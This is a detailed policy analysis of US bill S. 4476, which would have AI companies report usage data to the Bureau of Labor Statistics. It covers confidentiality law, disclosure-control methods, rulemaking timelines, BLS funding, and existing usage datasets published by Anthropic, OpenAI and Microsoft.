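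The department would have to either warn companies in advance that it might use their submissions in court or have BLS make the full pledge. If it gave the warning, the data would not meet CIPSEA's requirement that they be for exclusively statistical purposes. Under the full pledge, the Secretary would need Larkspur's consent to use its table against it, which Larkspur would be very unlikely to give. The full pledge looks like the better choice for a voluntary programme, because the enforcement power is narrow and companies' confidence is essential. Congress could also settle the question in the bill.

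Without CIPSEA, companies would have weaker protection. The Trade Secrets Act, which BLS lists among the laws that protect its data, bars the government from disclosing a firm's confidential statistical data. But S. 4476 does not stop the Labor Department from sharing Larkspur's table with another agency, such as one investigating antitrust violations, and it sets no penalty of its own for an official who leaks the table.

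Even with CIPSEA, the bill's FOIA exemption would be a useful backup. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the Census Act but not CIPSEA. The list omits statutes that no court has considered, so CIPSEA's absence doesn't mean BLS is wrong to rely on it.

CIPSEA could also help outside researchers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Confidentiality and Disclosure*, the agency can authorise researchers to handle restricted data as its agents, bound by the same law. If it did this for AI usage data, an approved economist could compare Larkspur's categories with its competitors' without making either table public. The bill neither provides for nor rules out such access.

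### Small counts

Even if company tables are kept secret, a reader may be able to work out figures in them from the published totals. Statisticians use methods called disclosure control to prevent this. Larkspur would need these methods to protect its users and customers before it submitted a table, and the department would need them to protect Larkspur before it published one.

The simplest method is to set a minimum size for each cell (each number in a table). Suppose Larkspur sets a minimum of ten users and finds that only four people in a small metropolitan area used the chatbot for translation. It withholds that count or merges the area with a neighbouring one. AI companies that publish their own usage reports apply similar minimums. The minimum has to apply to users rather than interactions, since four people could produce 900 interactions. There should also be a minimum number of employers,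 because 500 users in one town might all work for the same hospital.

Withholding one number is often not enough to keep it hidden. Suppose a state has 500 translation interactions, of which 300 come from one area, 188 from another and 12 from a third. If the table omits only the 12, a reader can recover it by subtracting 300 and 188 from 500. The department must therefore withhold a second, larger number, such as the 188. The reader can then work out only that the two withheld numbers add up to 200.

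### When one company can estimate another's data

A large count can still expose a company that supplied most of it. If one provider contributes 950 of 1,000 interactions, anyone who uses the published total to estimate that provider's count will be only about 5% too high. Under a dominance rule, the department would withhold any count in which the largest contributor's share exceeded a set limit, such as 90%.

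That rule can fail when a competitor uses its own data to estimate another's. Suppose three providers contribute 600, 390 and 10 interactions, and the department publishes only the total of 1,000. The second provider can subtract its own 390 and estimate the largest provider's count at 610, which is within 2% of the true figure. A minimum of three contributors would not prevent this. A 90% dominance rule would not either, because the largest provider's share is only 60%.

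Statistical agencies use the p-percent rule for such cases. Call the total T, the largest contribution x₁ and the second largest x₂. When the second provider subtracts its own data, its estimate is too high by whatever the smaller providers contributed:

R = T − x₁ − x₂

The department withholds the cell if R is less than p% of x₁. In the example, the smaller providers contribute an R of 10. If p is 10, they would need to contribute at least 60 (10% of 600), so the department withholds the total. The department needs to test only the second provider's estimate of the first, because every other provider's estimate of a competitor has at least as large a percentage error. The largest provider, for instance, would estimate the second at 400, about 2.6% above the true 390.

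This rule could remove a lot of data if a few companies dominate the market. The usual remedy is to merge cells, but merging doesn't help if the same two companies dominate everywhere. If the cell is merged with an identical one from a neighbouring state, the contributions become 1,200, 780 and 20, and the second provider can still estimate the largest provider's figure to within 2%. Even a national total could fail the test. If only two companies contribute to a cell, R is zero and each can calculate the other's figure exactly.

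A medium-sized provider could therefore affect what gets published more than its market share suggests. If a fourth company added 60 interactions to the original cell, R would rise to 70 and the department could publish the total. If that company later stopped submitting, the department would have to withhold the total again.

Some statistical agencies will publish a total that could reveal a company's figures, provided the company agrees. S. 4476 forbids the department from attributing data to a participating entity, and it is unclear whether that ban would still apply if the entity consented. Publishing percentages without totals would make it much harder to work out one company's figures by subtraction, but it would also hide real growth or decline in a task.

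### Added noise and differential privacy

The department could also add small random amounts, called noise, to the numbers it publishes. It might publish a true count of 1,000 as 1,013. An error of 20 hardly matters in a count of 72,000, but it could make a count of 40 useless.

Differential privacy, which the Census Bureau used in the 2020 census, sets a mathematical limit on what such a publication can reveal. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person's records and the other does not. Let M be the random procedure that turns a dataset into a published table. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible results,

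Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including one person's records can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more noise.

To apply this to AI usage data, the statistician caps the number of interactions that any one person can add to the table, say at 20, and chooses ε, say 1. The statistician then adds a random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks at zero. The distribution's scale is the cap divided by ε, here 20, so the average size of the error is also 20. Repeated publication weakens the guarantee. Four quarterly tables with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of up to 4 for someone who appears in all of them.

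This protects users but would not stop one of the three providers from estimating another's figure. With noise of that size, the published total might be 985 or 1,020 instead of 1,000, and the second provider would estimate the largest provider's figure at 595 or 630. To give a whole company the same protection, D and D′ would have to differ by all of that company's data. The noise would then have to average about 600 on a total of 1,000, which would make the published total useless. Differential privacy works best when each contributor is a small part of the total, which is true of individual chatbot users but not of the largest providers.

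### Non-binding guidance and a binding duty

The bill does not choose among these methods. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary of Labor must issue "non-binding guidance" on acceptable ways to combine and anonymise data. But section 5 states that a participating entity "shall apply" techniques "consistent with" that guidance. If the guidance recommends a minimum of ten users per cell and Larkspur uses five, Larkspur may have violated section 5, even though the guidance itself is not binding.

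The two provisions can work together if the guidance describes a range of acceptable methods and companies may choose an equivalent one. But if the department treats the guidance as a fixed standard, a company could object that it is really a regulation. Agencies generally have to invite public comment before they issue binding rules, but not before they issue guidance.

Within the same 180 days, the Secretary must also issue regulations that clarify how far companies have to aggregate and anonymise their data. The department could set firm minimums in those regulations and use the guidance for technical advice.

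The bill's enforcement clause covers only misrepresentation, so it would not apply to a company that anonymised its data poorly but described its methods honestly. A customer whose data the company exposed could still sue for breach of contract.

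## How the Labor Department would combine and publish the data

Under section 6 of the bill, the Secretary of Labor would run the programme through the Commissioner of Labor Statistics, who heads the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), and coordinate with the Census Bureau. The bill does not divide the work between the two bureaus, but they already share the Current Population Survey, for which the Census Bureau interviews households and BLS publishes the employment figures.

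The president's 2027 budget proposes moving the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department, according to *2026 Midyear Update*, a review for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026). The move might make it easier to coordinate with the Census Bureau, but under S. 4476 as written, the Secretary of Labor would then have to act through an official in another department.

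The move could also limit how BLS protects the data. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau from adding random noise to its statistics, but still let it withhold numbers or merge categories. The order does not apply to BLS while it remains in the Labor Department.

### The database and the annual report

The bill's deadline of 180 days after enactment applies only to guidance and regulations. The bill sets no date for the database to open or for the first report, and doesn't specify how often BLS must update the database. However, Sen. Warner's office describes in its summary a process to collect and publish the data within 180 days of enactment, and FedScoop reported the same deadline.

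The report to Congress only has to summarise what companies submitted. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) could compare AI use with employment, but the bill does not require it to. The bill also does not require BLS to publish how many companies participated or estimate their share of all AI use. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether the data represent the whole country or only a few companies' customers.

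The Secretary must also ensure that no published dataset, analysis or report attributes submitted data to a specific participating entity or an identifiable person. This limits BLS's explanations as well as its tables. If coding's share of AI use fell because one large provider changed how it counted, BLS might have to describe the cause too vaguely for readers to judge its importance. Publishing only a list of participants would probably be lawful, since it attributes no data to anyone. Companies could still publish their own figures, though competitors might then subtract them from a combined total.

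### Is 180 days enough?

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, considers them and explains its final choices. Comment periods usually last 30 to 60 days. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews rules it considers significant, such as those that raise novel policy issues, before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it publishes the final version. Each review can take up to 90 days. Two 90-day reviews and a 60-day comment period would take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule.

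A simpler rule could be much quicker. If the department drafted it in 45 days, avoided White House review, allowed 30 days for comments and spent 60 days considering them, it would finish in 135 days. The department would also need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which applies when an agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies, even if answering is voluntary. Approval normally requires two comment periods, one of 60 days and one of 30. The department could run the first alongside the comment period for the rule, but S. 4476 does not exempt the department from either period.

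The Labor Department could meet the deadline, but this is unlikely because the programme is new and has difficult definitions to settle. Agencies can sometimes issue a rule first and take comments later, but section 4 of the bill requires notice and comment for the task categories. The bill has no penalty for missing the deadline. A late start might do less harm than rushed categories, since changing them later would interrupt the trends researchers want to follow.

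### Task categories by rule and by guidance

Section 4 of the bill requires the Secretary to establish the task categories by rule and update them periodically. Section 6 requires the Secretary to issue non-binding guidance on the categories' "definitions and classifications" and on standard reporting formats. The guidance and the regulations are due within the same 180 days, so officials might have to define the categories before they have finished choosing them.

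The two clauses are compatible if the rule names the categories and the guidance explains how to handle borderline cases. The rule might list coding and analysis, and the guidance might place debugging under coding. But the guidance on borderline cases, which matters most for comparing companies, would then be optional. Larkspur, the invented chatbot company, could count debugging as analysis and still use every category in the rule. The bill's requirement to apply techniques consistent with the guidance covers only privacy methods, not task definitions.

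The department could avoid this by putting the main definitions in the rule and leaving worked examples to the guidance. But each change to a definition would then require another round of notice and comment, which is slow for a technology whose uses change within months. When the department changed a category, it could ask companies to report one quarter under both the old and new definitions, so researchers could measure how much the change affected the figures.

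### Why companies' percentages do not simply add up

Suppose two providers submit data for the same quarter:

| Provider | All interactions | Coding share | Coding interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 37% | 37 million |
| B | 900 million | 5% | 45 million |
| Combined | 1,000 million | 8.2% | 82 million |

The simple average of 37% and 5% is 21%, more than two and a half times the true combined share. It gives A the same influence as B, although B handles nine times as many interactions. To find the true share, the department has to weight each company's percentage by its volume. If nᵢ is a company's number of interactions and pᵢ is its coding share, then

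combined share = Σnᵢpᵢ / Σnᵢ

The bill does not expressly request volumes. The department could include them in its reporting format, but that format would also be non-binding guidance. Some companies might refuse to report their volumes because they show how fast the companies are growing.

A possible compromise is to let companies report their volume in bands. If Company A reported 50 million to 250 million and Company B reported 500 million to 1 billion, the combined coding share could be anywhere from 6.5% to 15.7%. That range is wide, but it excludes the simple average.

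With exact volumes, the combined coding share could still change when a new provider started reporting. If a third provider with 500 million interactions and a 20% coding share joined in the next quarter, the combined share would rise from 8.2% to 12.1% even if nobody had changed how they used AI. To avoid this, the department could calculate each quarter's change from companies that reported in both quarters, just as BLS's payroll survey estimates monthly changes in employment from businesses that reported in both months.

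### Messages, conversations and agents

The weighted share is also valid only if both providers count the same thing. If A counts conversations and B counts messages, the total of 1,000 million has no clear meaning. If A's conversations average five messages each, whether or not they are about coding, A's volume is 500 million messages, of which 185 million are for coding. The combined coding share is then 16.4%, twice the original figure.

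The department could measure use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to account for long jobs by AI agents. But a few agents working through large programs could then outweigh millions of short questions. It would be safer to report agent tasks in a separate table, with their number and typical length, than to use one unit for both tasks and questions.

The department would also need to separate work use from personal use, which the bill's list does not do. This distinction could change the results more than the choice of unit. Suppose 60 million of A's interactions are for work, 30 million of them for coding, and 180 million of B's are for work, 36 million of them for coding. Coding would then be 27.5% of AI use at work, compared with 8.2% of all use.

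Companies can't perfectly separate work use from personal use. A provider could count everything on a business account as work, but that would miss work done on personal accounts. It could instead use a program to classify conversations by content. The program would probably label the Columbus bookkeeper's email from a supplier as work, but a question about a spreadsheet formula could be about a company's accounts or a family's holiday budget. The table would be more accurate with an "unclear" column for conversations that could be either.

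### Federal classifications of jobs and tasks

The government already classifies occupations and tasks. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use for employment statistics, has 867 detailed occupations, such as bookkeeping clerks, in 23 major groups. O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, describes the work in roughly 19,000 task statements. It also groups similar tasks from different occupations into more than 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 332 intermediate and 41 general ones.

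O*NET's occupations follow the SOC, so researchers could link AI usage data classified by O*NET task to official figures on jobs and wages. But the link would show which occupations normally do a task, not who asked the AI to do it. If Larkspur matched the bookkeeper's request to a translator's task, the data might seem to show a translator using AI. Larkspur would have to know the bookkeeper's occupation to assign the right SOC code, and it probably doesn't.

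A company could hardly publish reliable state figures for O*NET's thousands of tasks, since many of the counts would be too small to release. The 41 general activities are more manageable, but one of them, "Working with Computers", includes both programming and data entry, which AI may affect very differently. O*NET also has no categories for much of what people do with chatbots in their private lives.

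The Census Bureau's household pulse survey offers a more modest model, a list of 11 tasks written for questions about AI at work. The bill tells the department to consider aligning with existing federal data collection when it tries to limit the reporting burden. If companies used the same list, researchers could compare what workers remember doing with what company logs record. The two measures would still differ, because the survey counts workers and the logs count interactions.

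### The working group on age and occupation

The bill's only provision aimed directly at entry-level workers is a working group on data that combine age with occupation. The group would not depend on AI companies' cooperation, but the bill does not set a deadline for it, list its members or require it to publish a report. The group would develop a process that the agencies might or might not use.

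The CPS already records age and occupation, but too few people answer it to show monthly changes among young workers in most occupations. Its response rate fell to a record low of 64% in November 2025, according to Pierson and colleagues. At that rate, a sample of 60,000 households might cover roughly 45,000 employed people. An occupation with 1% of US employment, about 1.6 million workers, would account for about 450 of them. If 8% of those were aged 22 to 25, the estimate of that group's size would be based on about 36 people.

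The table compares that monthly sample with larger ones. The American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly Census Bureau survey, also records age and occupation, and its public data file covers about 1% of the population. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error for the estimated number of young workers in the occupation. They assume simple random samples, so the real margins would be wider.

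| Data | Employed people | In the occupation | Aged 22 to 25 | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS, one month | 45,000 | 450 | 36 | ±33% |
| CPS, 12 months combined | 135,000 | 1,350 | 108 | ±19% |
| ACS public file, one year | 1.6 million | 16,000 | 1,280 | ±5% |

The Current Population Survey interviews the same households repeatedly, so twelve months of data include only about three times as many different people as one month. Combining months also makes it harder to see when a change began. The American Community Survey is large enough to produce estimates for many occupations, but its results come out once a year, months after the year ends.

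Larger samples would reduce the margin of error, but only modestly. In an April 2026 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), senators asked for $10 million to enlarge the CPS sample and $20 million to modernise the survey. They argued that gaps in federal data were especially worrying for younger and early-career workers. They did not say in the letter how many households the $10 million would add. If the sample grew by a quarter, the monthly margin in the example would fall from 33% to 29%.

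Other sources are bigger but lack workers' ages, their occupations, or both. The monthly payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. It collects employment, hours and earnings, but not ages or occupations. BLS's Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics survey collects occupations but not ages, while the LEHD records identify workers' ages but not their occupations.

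The working group's most promising task may therefore be to link records the government already holds, such as ACS answers on occupation and LEHD records of employment. The group would also have to define "entry-level." Age is a convenient proxy, but it leaves out a 45-year-old in the first year of a new career and includes a 24-year-old electrician with six years' experience.

### BLS's capacity at the end of 2026

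BLS has a permanent commissioner again. President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer in August 2025 after a weak employment report and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined BLS in 2015, in a 51 to 47 vote on a group of nominees. Mutikani (2026) reported in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that private economists and a former commissioner welcomed the choice. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any changes to data or methods, which should reassure companies deciding whether to trust BLS with their figures.

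The new commissioner has a smaller agency to run. BLS had 1,846 employees on 1 July 2026, about a fifth fewer than the 2,321 it had in fiscal year 2024. On the same date, 12 of its 36 leadership positions were vacant, including the commissioner's. BLS has started hiring again, but most of the advertised jobs are entry-level, according to Mutikani. The AI programme would need experienced staff to write definitions, negotiate with companies and check tables for disclosure risks. The Census Bureau, BLS's partner, had no permanent director in July and no nominee for the post.

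BLS has already reduced the sample for the consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. It has also announced that it will publish state figures from JOLTS yearly instead of monthly, which would give researchers less to compare with quarterly AI data by state. The American Statistical Association reported that BLS had suspended researchers' access to confidential data through the federal network of research data centres. If that suspension continued, outside economists would find it harder to check AI companies' submissions. The administration also disbanded the advisory committees that could have helped BLS decide what counts as an interaction.

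*Consequences of austerity*, from the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, notes that response rates for one of BLS's main surveys were already falling before the recent cuts. It argues that BLS needs both more money and better survey methods. An advantage of the bill's approach is that company logs could supply information on AI use without another questionnaire.

S. 4476 authorises no money for the programme. Even if it did, Congress would still have to appropriate the funds separately. Without an appropriation, BLS would have to pay for the programme from its existing budget, which is $708.5 million for fiscal year 2026. After inflation, that budget is 20.5% smaller than in 2009, according to Pierson and colleagues.

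According to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), the president requested $668 million for BLS for 2027, and the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $716.5 million. The Friends of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), a support group whose leaders include two former commissioners, asked for at least $754 million. It also asked that BLS be allowed to keep unspent money for later years, so it could keep publishing during a government shutdown. The 43-day shutdown in 2025 prevented BLS from collecting October's household data, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month.

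Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when the fiscal year began on 1 October. ABC News' *Senate approves funding bill to avoid a shutdown before the election* (2026) reported that the Senate passed a stopgap in August to fund agencies into early December. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its spending bills on 16 November. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's spending and bar them from starting new projects, so work under S. 4476 might have had to wait even if Congress had enacted the bill quickly.

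The AI programme would probably cost far less than a national survey because companies would do the counting. But BLS would have little money to spare for it. With inflation at 2.5%, BLS would need about $726 million in 2027 to maintain its purchasing power, roughly $10 million more than the House bill provides. The House's $8 million increase is also smaller than the $10 million senators requested for the larger CPS sample alone.

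## What AI companies already publish about AI use at work

BLS could build on the AI usage data that some companies already publish. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both sort much of their users' activity by the Labor Department's O*NET categories, so their releases give a fair idea of what submissions under S. 4476 might look like. The releases come out faster than the bill would allow and cover several subjects it doesn't list. But the two companies count different things, and most of their figures leave out employers that buy AI under contract.

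### How Anthropic sorts conversations

Anthropic's main series is the Economic Index, which it began in early 2025. To learn what people do with Claude without having staff read what they write, Anthropic has Claude read it instead, using a tool first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the tool extracts general patterns and omits private details.

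Claude answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar answers. Claude writes a short description of each group, and the system discards groups with too few users or conversations. Anthropic's researchers see only the descriptions and each group's share of the total. If the bookkeeper in Columbus had used Claude, the researchers might see a group described as "translate business correspondence", but not the supplier's email.

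For the Economic Index, Claude also picks the O*NET task that best matches each conversation. This links the conversation to an occupation, though not necessarily the user's. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) surveyed users about their jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of Claude sessions, so managers were apparently using Claude mostly for other kinds of work.

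### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic also sorts conversations by how the user and Claude divide the work. It has five types, which it combines into two groups:

- **Automation:** the user hands over a whole task (directive), or lets Claude do the task and sends back results or corrections (feedback loop).
- **Augmentation:** the user develops something together with Claude (task iteration), asks Claude to check the user's own work (validation), or asks for an explanation (learning).

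Anthropic's example of a directive conversation is a request to translate a document, so the bookkeeper's request would count as automation. That would be true even if the bookkeeper then spent half an hour correcting the translation, because the log ends when the conversation does. The labels describe only what happens in the chat, so they don't show whether an employer has automated a job.

The groups are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which many people would call working on the email together. If a company moved such conversations from feedback loop to task iteration, its automation share would fall without any change in how people worked. The bill doesn't mention this distinction, so the Labor Department would have to decide whether to ask for it.

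### What people use Claude for

For its June 2026 report, the newest in the series, Anthropic sampled conversations every day, whereas each earlier report relied on a single week. The new sample covers ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent for office work. Claude classified its main output in each conversation. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). In work conversations, documents and reports were the most common (20%), followed by explanations (9%), emails (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%).

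The type of output often doesn't reveal whether a conversation was for work. Anthropic classed 42% of translation conversations as work and 44% as personal. A federal figure for translation that didn't separate the two would be of little use to someone studying translators' jobs. Separating them would matter much less for marketing content, since 80% of those conversations were for work.

The daily data also show how much a short sample can mislead. Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax-related conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

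For its March report, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February on Claude.ai, its consumer product, and its API, which other software uses to access Claude. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations, although those occupations make up about 4% of US employment. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to students' winter holidays in some countries.

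Anthropic reports that people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in about 49% of occupations. This figure is cumulative across all of the company's samples, so it shows how widely people have tried Claude but is weak evidence of how much of their work they now do with it.

A task's share of AI use can also differ from its share of working time. Anthropic examined 207,049 sessions of research use in a study published in November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis.

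### Differences between states

Anthropic has published usage figures by state since September 2025, and its online dashboard now covers every US state. The company adjusts the figures for each state's working-age population so that California doesn't rank first merely because of its size. In the 2025 data, coding did not dominate in the states with the highest use per person.

The gap in use between states is narrowing. The five states with the highest use per person made up 30% of the sum of all states' per-person use in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. If use per person were equal everywhere, any five states would make up about 10%. Anthropic had estimated that states would reach roughly equal use per person in two to five years, but revised this to five to nine years after adding the February data. One more sample changed the forecast so much that it deserves little weight, which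 also shows why a longer series would be useful.

These figures cover only Claude's customers. A state could rank low because its residents rarely use AI or because they prefer ChatGPT, and Anthropic's data can't show which. A federal database that combined data from several companies could better distinguish the two if the large companies took part.

### Business customers

Anthropic's best evidence on business use comes from the API. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. By February 2026, the automation share of API traffic had fallen sharply. In the February sample, the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, compared with 19% on Claude.ai. Sales outreach (such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them) and financial trading (such as monitoring markets) had each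 at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months.

The API data also illustrate the counting problem that BLS would face with AI agents. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's system labels each one as a separate task, so one programmer's afternoon can produce many entries, while a conversation on Claude.ai produces one. The data cover only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly, which leaves out companies that use Claude through another firm's cloud service.

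OpenAI has studied employers that buy ChatGPT for their staff, including those on ChatGPT Enterprise, its contract-based plan. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that from 20 April to 22 November 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. Much of the growth therefore came from people switching models rather than from heavier use overall.

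The researchers, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, also compared 19 types of department. Staff tended to shift more of their requests to the top models where a new model had improved more on a test of professional tasks (a correlation of 0.34). With only 19 departments, that could easily be due to chance.

This study is encouraging for the bill in one respect, because OpenAI published combined statistics on customers with contracts. This suggests that at least some enterprise contracts allow such publication.

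### OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *How people are using ChatGPT* what it called the largest study to date of consumer ChatGPT use. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, OpenAI researchers and academic economists took a random sample of 1.58 million messages that logged-in adults had sent between May 2024 and July 2025. The sample covered only consumer accounts. An automated system classified each message by topic, by intention and by whether it was for work.

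Personal use of ChatGPT grew faster than work use, with messages unrelated to work rising from 53% to more than 70% of the total, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Writing made up 40% of use at work, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT is now used more for personal tasks than work, study finds* (2025), and two-thirds of writing messages were requests to edit, critique or translate existing text. OpenAI would therefore have counted the bookkeeper's request as writing, whereas the bill lists writing and translation as separate categories.

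The researchers also sorted messages into "asking" for information, "doing" (requests to produce something), and "expressing" a view or feeling. "Doing" made up 56% of messages at work. It resembles Anthropic's automation category but isn't the same. OpenAI would classify a request for an explanation as "asking", while Anthropic would classify it as "learning". If a user and chatbot revised a draft together, OpenAI might count that as "doing" and Anthropic as augmentation.

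OpenAI's team also matched work messages to O*NET activities. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people in very different professions used ChatGPT for similar things. Teachers, for example, used it most for "documenting/recording information", not for teaching. If that pattern holds, task counts alone would be a poor way to tell which occupations are using AI.

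### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI publishes a recurring dataset called Signals. The October 2026 edition, described in *Signals individual data* (2026), uses a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026. It covers free and paid ChatGPT accounts that individuals manage themselves, but omits enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The company warns that the dataset probably underrepresents business and technical use.

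Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that work has fallen from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests. Writing now makes up 21.4% of all requests and has dropped behind advice. Total use has grown enormously, so the falling share doesn't mean that people use ChatGPT less for work. Some employees have probably also moved to employer-paid accounts, which are not in the data.

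The old and new series are also hard to compare. In the 2025 study, the share of messages about work had fallen below 30% by the middle of that year, while the figure for September 2026 is 32.2%. The share may have risen, or OpenAI may have changed how it samples or classifies messages.

The newest part of Signals sorts consumer messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 of O*NET's intermediate work activities (OpenAI, *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, 2026). In the United States, making decisions accounts for the largest share of work requests, at 21.6% (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026). The share of requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year, and the share for computer tasks fell to 6.7%.

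### Work that belongs to another occupation

OpenAI has also gone further than the bill by including users' occupations. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed a random sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users' individual ChatGPT accounts. It identified occupations from the department and role the same users had given when they signed up for ChatGPT Business, a plan for workplaces. The study covers eight groups: customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales.

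A model matches each message to a detailed O*NET activity, using up to nine earlier messages for context. Chin and Richmond then compare the activity with those O*NET links to the user's occupation. They count the message as generic if most of the occupation groups share the activity, as with writing emails.

| Type of message | Share of work-related messages |
|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% |
| Within the user's occupation | 21.8% |
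| Associated with another occupation | 16.8% |

OpenAI emphasizes a larger figure, 43.5%. This is the share for other occupations when generic messages are excluded, or 16.8 / (16.8 + 21.8). Both figures are correct, but 16.8% better reflects what people send.

The results vary with the method. Chin and Richmond report that between 11% and 30% of messages in each group cross an occupational boundary. In a separate comparison, they assign each activity to the single occupation it most resembles and get 35.2% for designers. That rule probably counts some tasks that designers often do as outside design.

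Among people with average message volumes, 18.9% of messages in workspaces with two to five seats were about other occupations' work, compared with 16.3% in workspaces with more than 100 seats. This may be because small firms have fewer specialists to ask. Among the heaviest users, the share did not consistently rise or fall with workspace size.

The study shows that an AI company can sometimes produce data on AI use by occupation, which the bill's list omits and many researchers want most. It doesn't establish that AI has broadened anyone's job. Chin and Richmond say they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI, or whether anyone used ChatGPT's answers. Some O*NET descriptions are also old, so a message may seem to fall outside a person's occupation only because the job changed years ago.

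### Microsoft and Google

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, analysed 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. A model matched each conversation to the O*NET work activities the user was trying to do and, separately, to those Copilot performed. For example, if a mechanic asks how to fix a gearbox, the user's activity is repairing a machine and Copilot's is explaining how to do it.

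In about 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities had nothing in common, so task categories based on only one set could mislead. If BLS counted the mechanic's conversation under repairs, a reader might think AI was repairing machines. If BLS counted it under teaching, the data wouldn't show that AI was being used in repair work. The bill calls only for a distribution by task, without specifying whether that means the worker's task or the AI's. The Microsoft data are more than two years old, however, and predate the widespread use of AI agents.

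Google doesn't appear to publish a comparable dataset on its chatbot, Gemini. This is a large gap because Gemini is one of the most widely used AI products. S. 4476 might lead Google to contribute figures it would rather not publish under its own name.

### How the datasets compare

| | Anthropic Economic Index | OpenAI Signals | *Work at the Frontier* | Microsoft's Copilot study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
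| Unit counted | Conversation or API exchange | Message | Message | Conversation |
| Products | Claude chat, Cowork and direct API traffic; some results for Claude Code | ChatGPT accounts managed by individuals | Individual ChatGPT accounts of people with a known role at work | Bing Copilot |
| Task categories | O*NET tasks; more than 30 types of output | Broad topics; 165 O*NET activities | O*NET activities, compared with the user's occupation | O*NET activities, for both user and AI |
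| Geography | Countries and US states | Countries, with some US figures | US as a whole | US as a whole |
| Age | None | Self-reported age groups | None | None |
| Privacy method | Claude classifies; small groups removed | Automated classification; countries with little data left out | ChatGPT classifies; nobody reads the messages | Anonymised conversations; a model classifies |
| Public availability | Dashboard and data download | Data download, free to reuse with credit | Report | Paper with results by occupation |

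The difference in units is large in practice. Anthropic found that people who produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude, while those who used Claude Code typically wrote a single prompt.

### Testing the data against the bill's four categories

**Task.** Anthropic and OpenAI could both report how use divides among tasks, but neither now uses the bill's example categories. OpenAI would have to separate translation from writing and add a category for requests to make or analyse images and other media. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that these media requests are the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT and make up 7.8% of messages. O*NET activities would be easier to use as shared categories because Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all used them, though at different levels of detail and only for part of their data.

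Anthropic already publishes figures by state. OpenAI publishes its data on work activities by country, so it would have to produce a new breakdown for the bill. Neither company's main releases cover metropolitan areas.

**Age.** OpenAI has usable age data for users who gave their age. In its 2025 study, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages from adults whose age was known (Gizmodo). Anthropic's June report has no age data, although its survey asks how many years people have worked.

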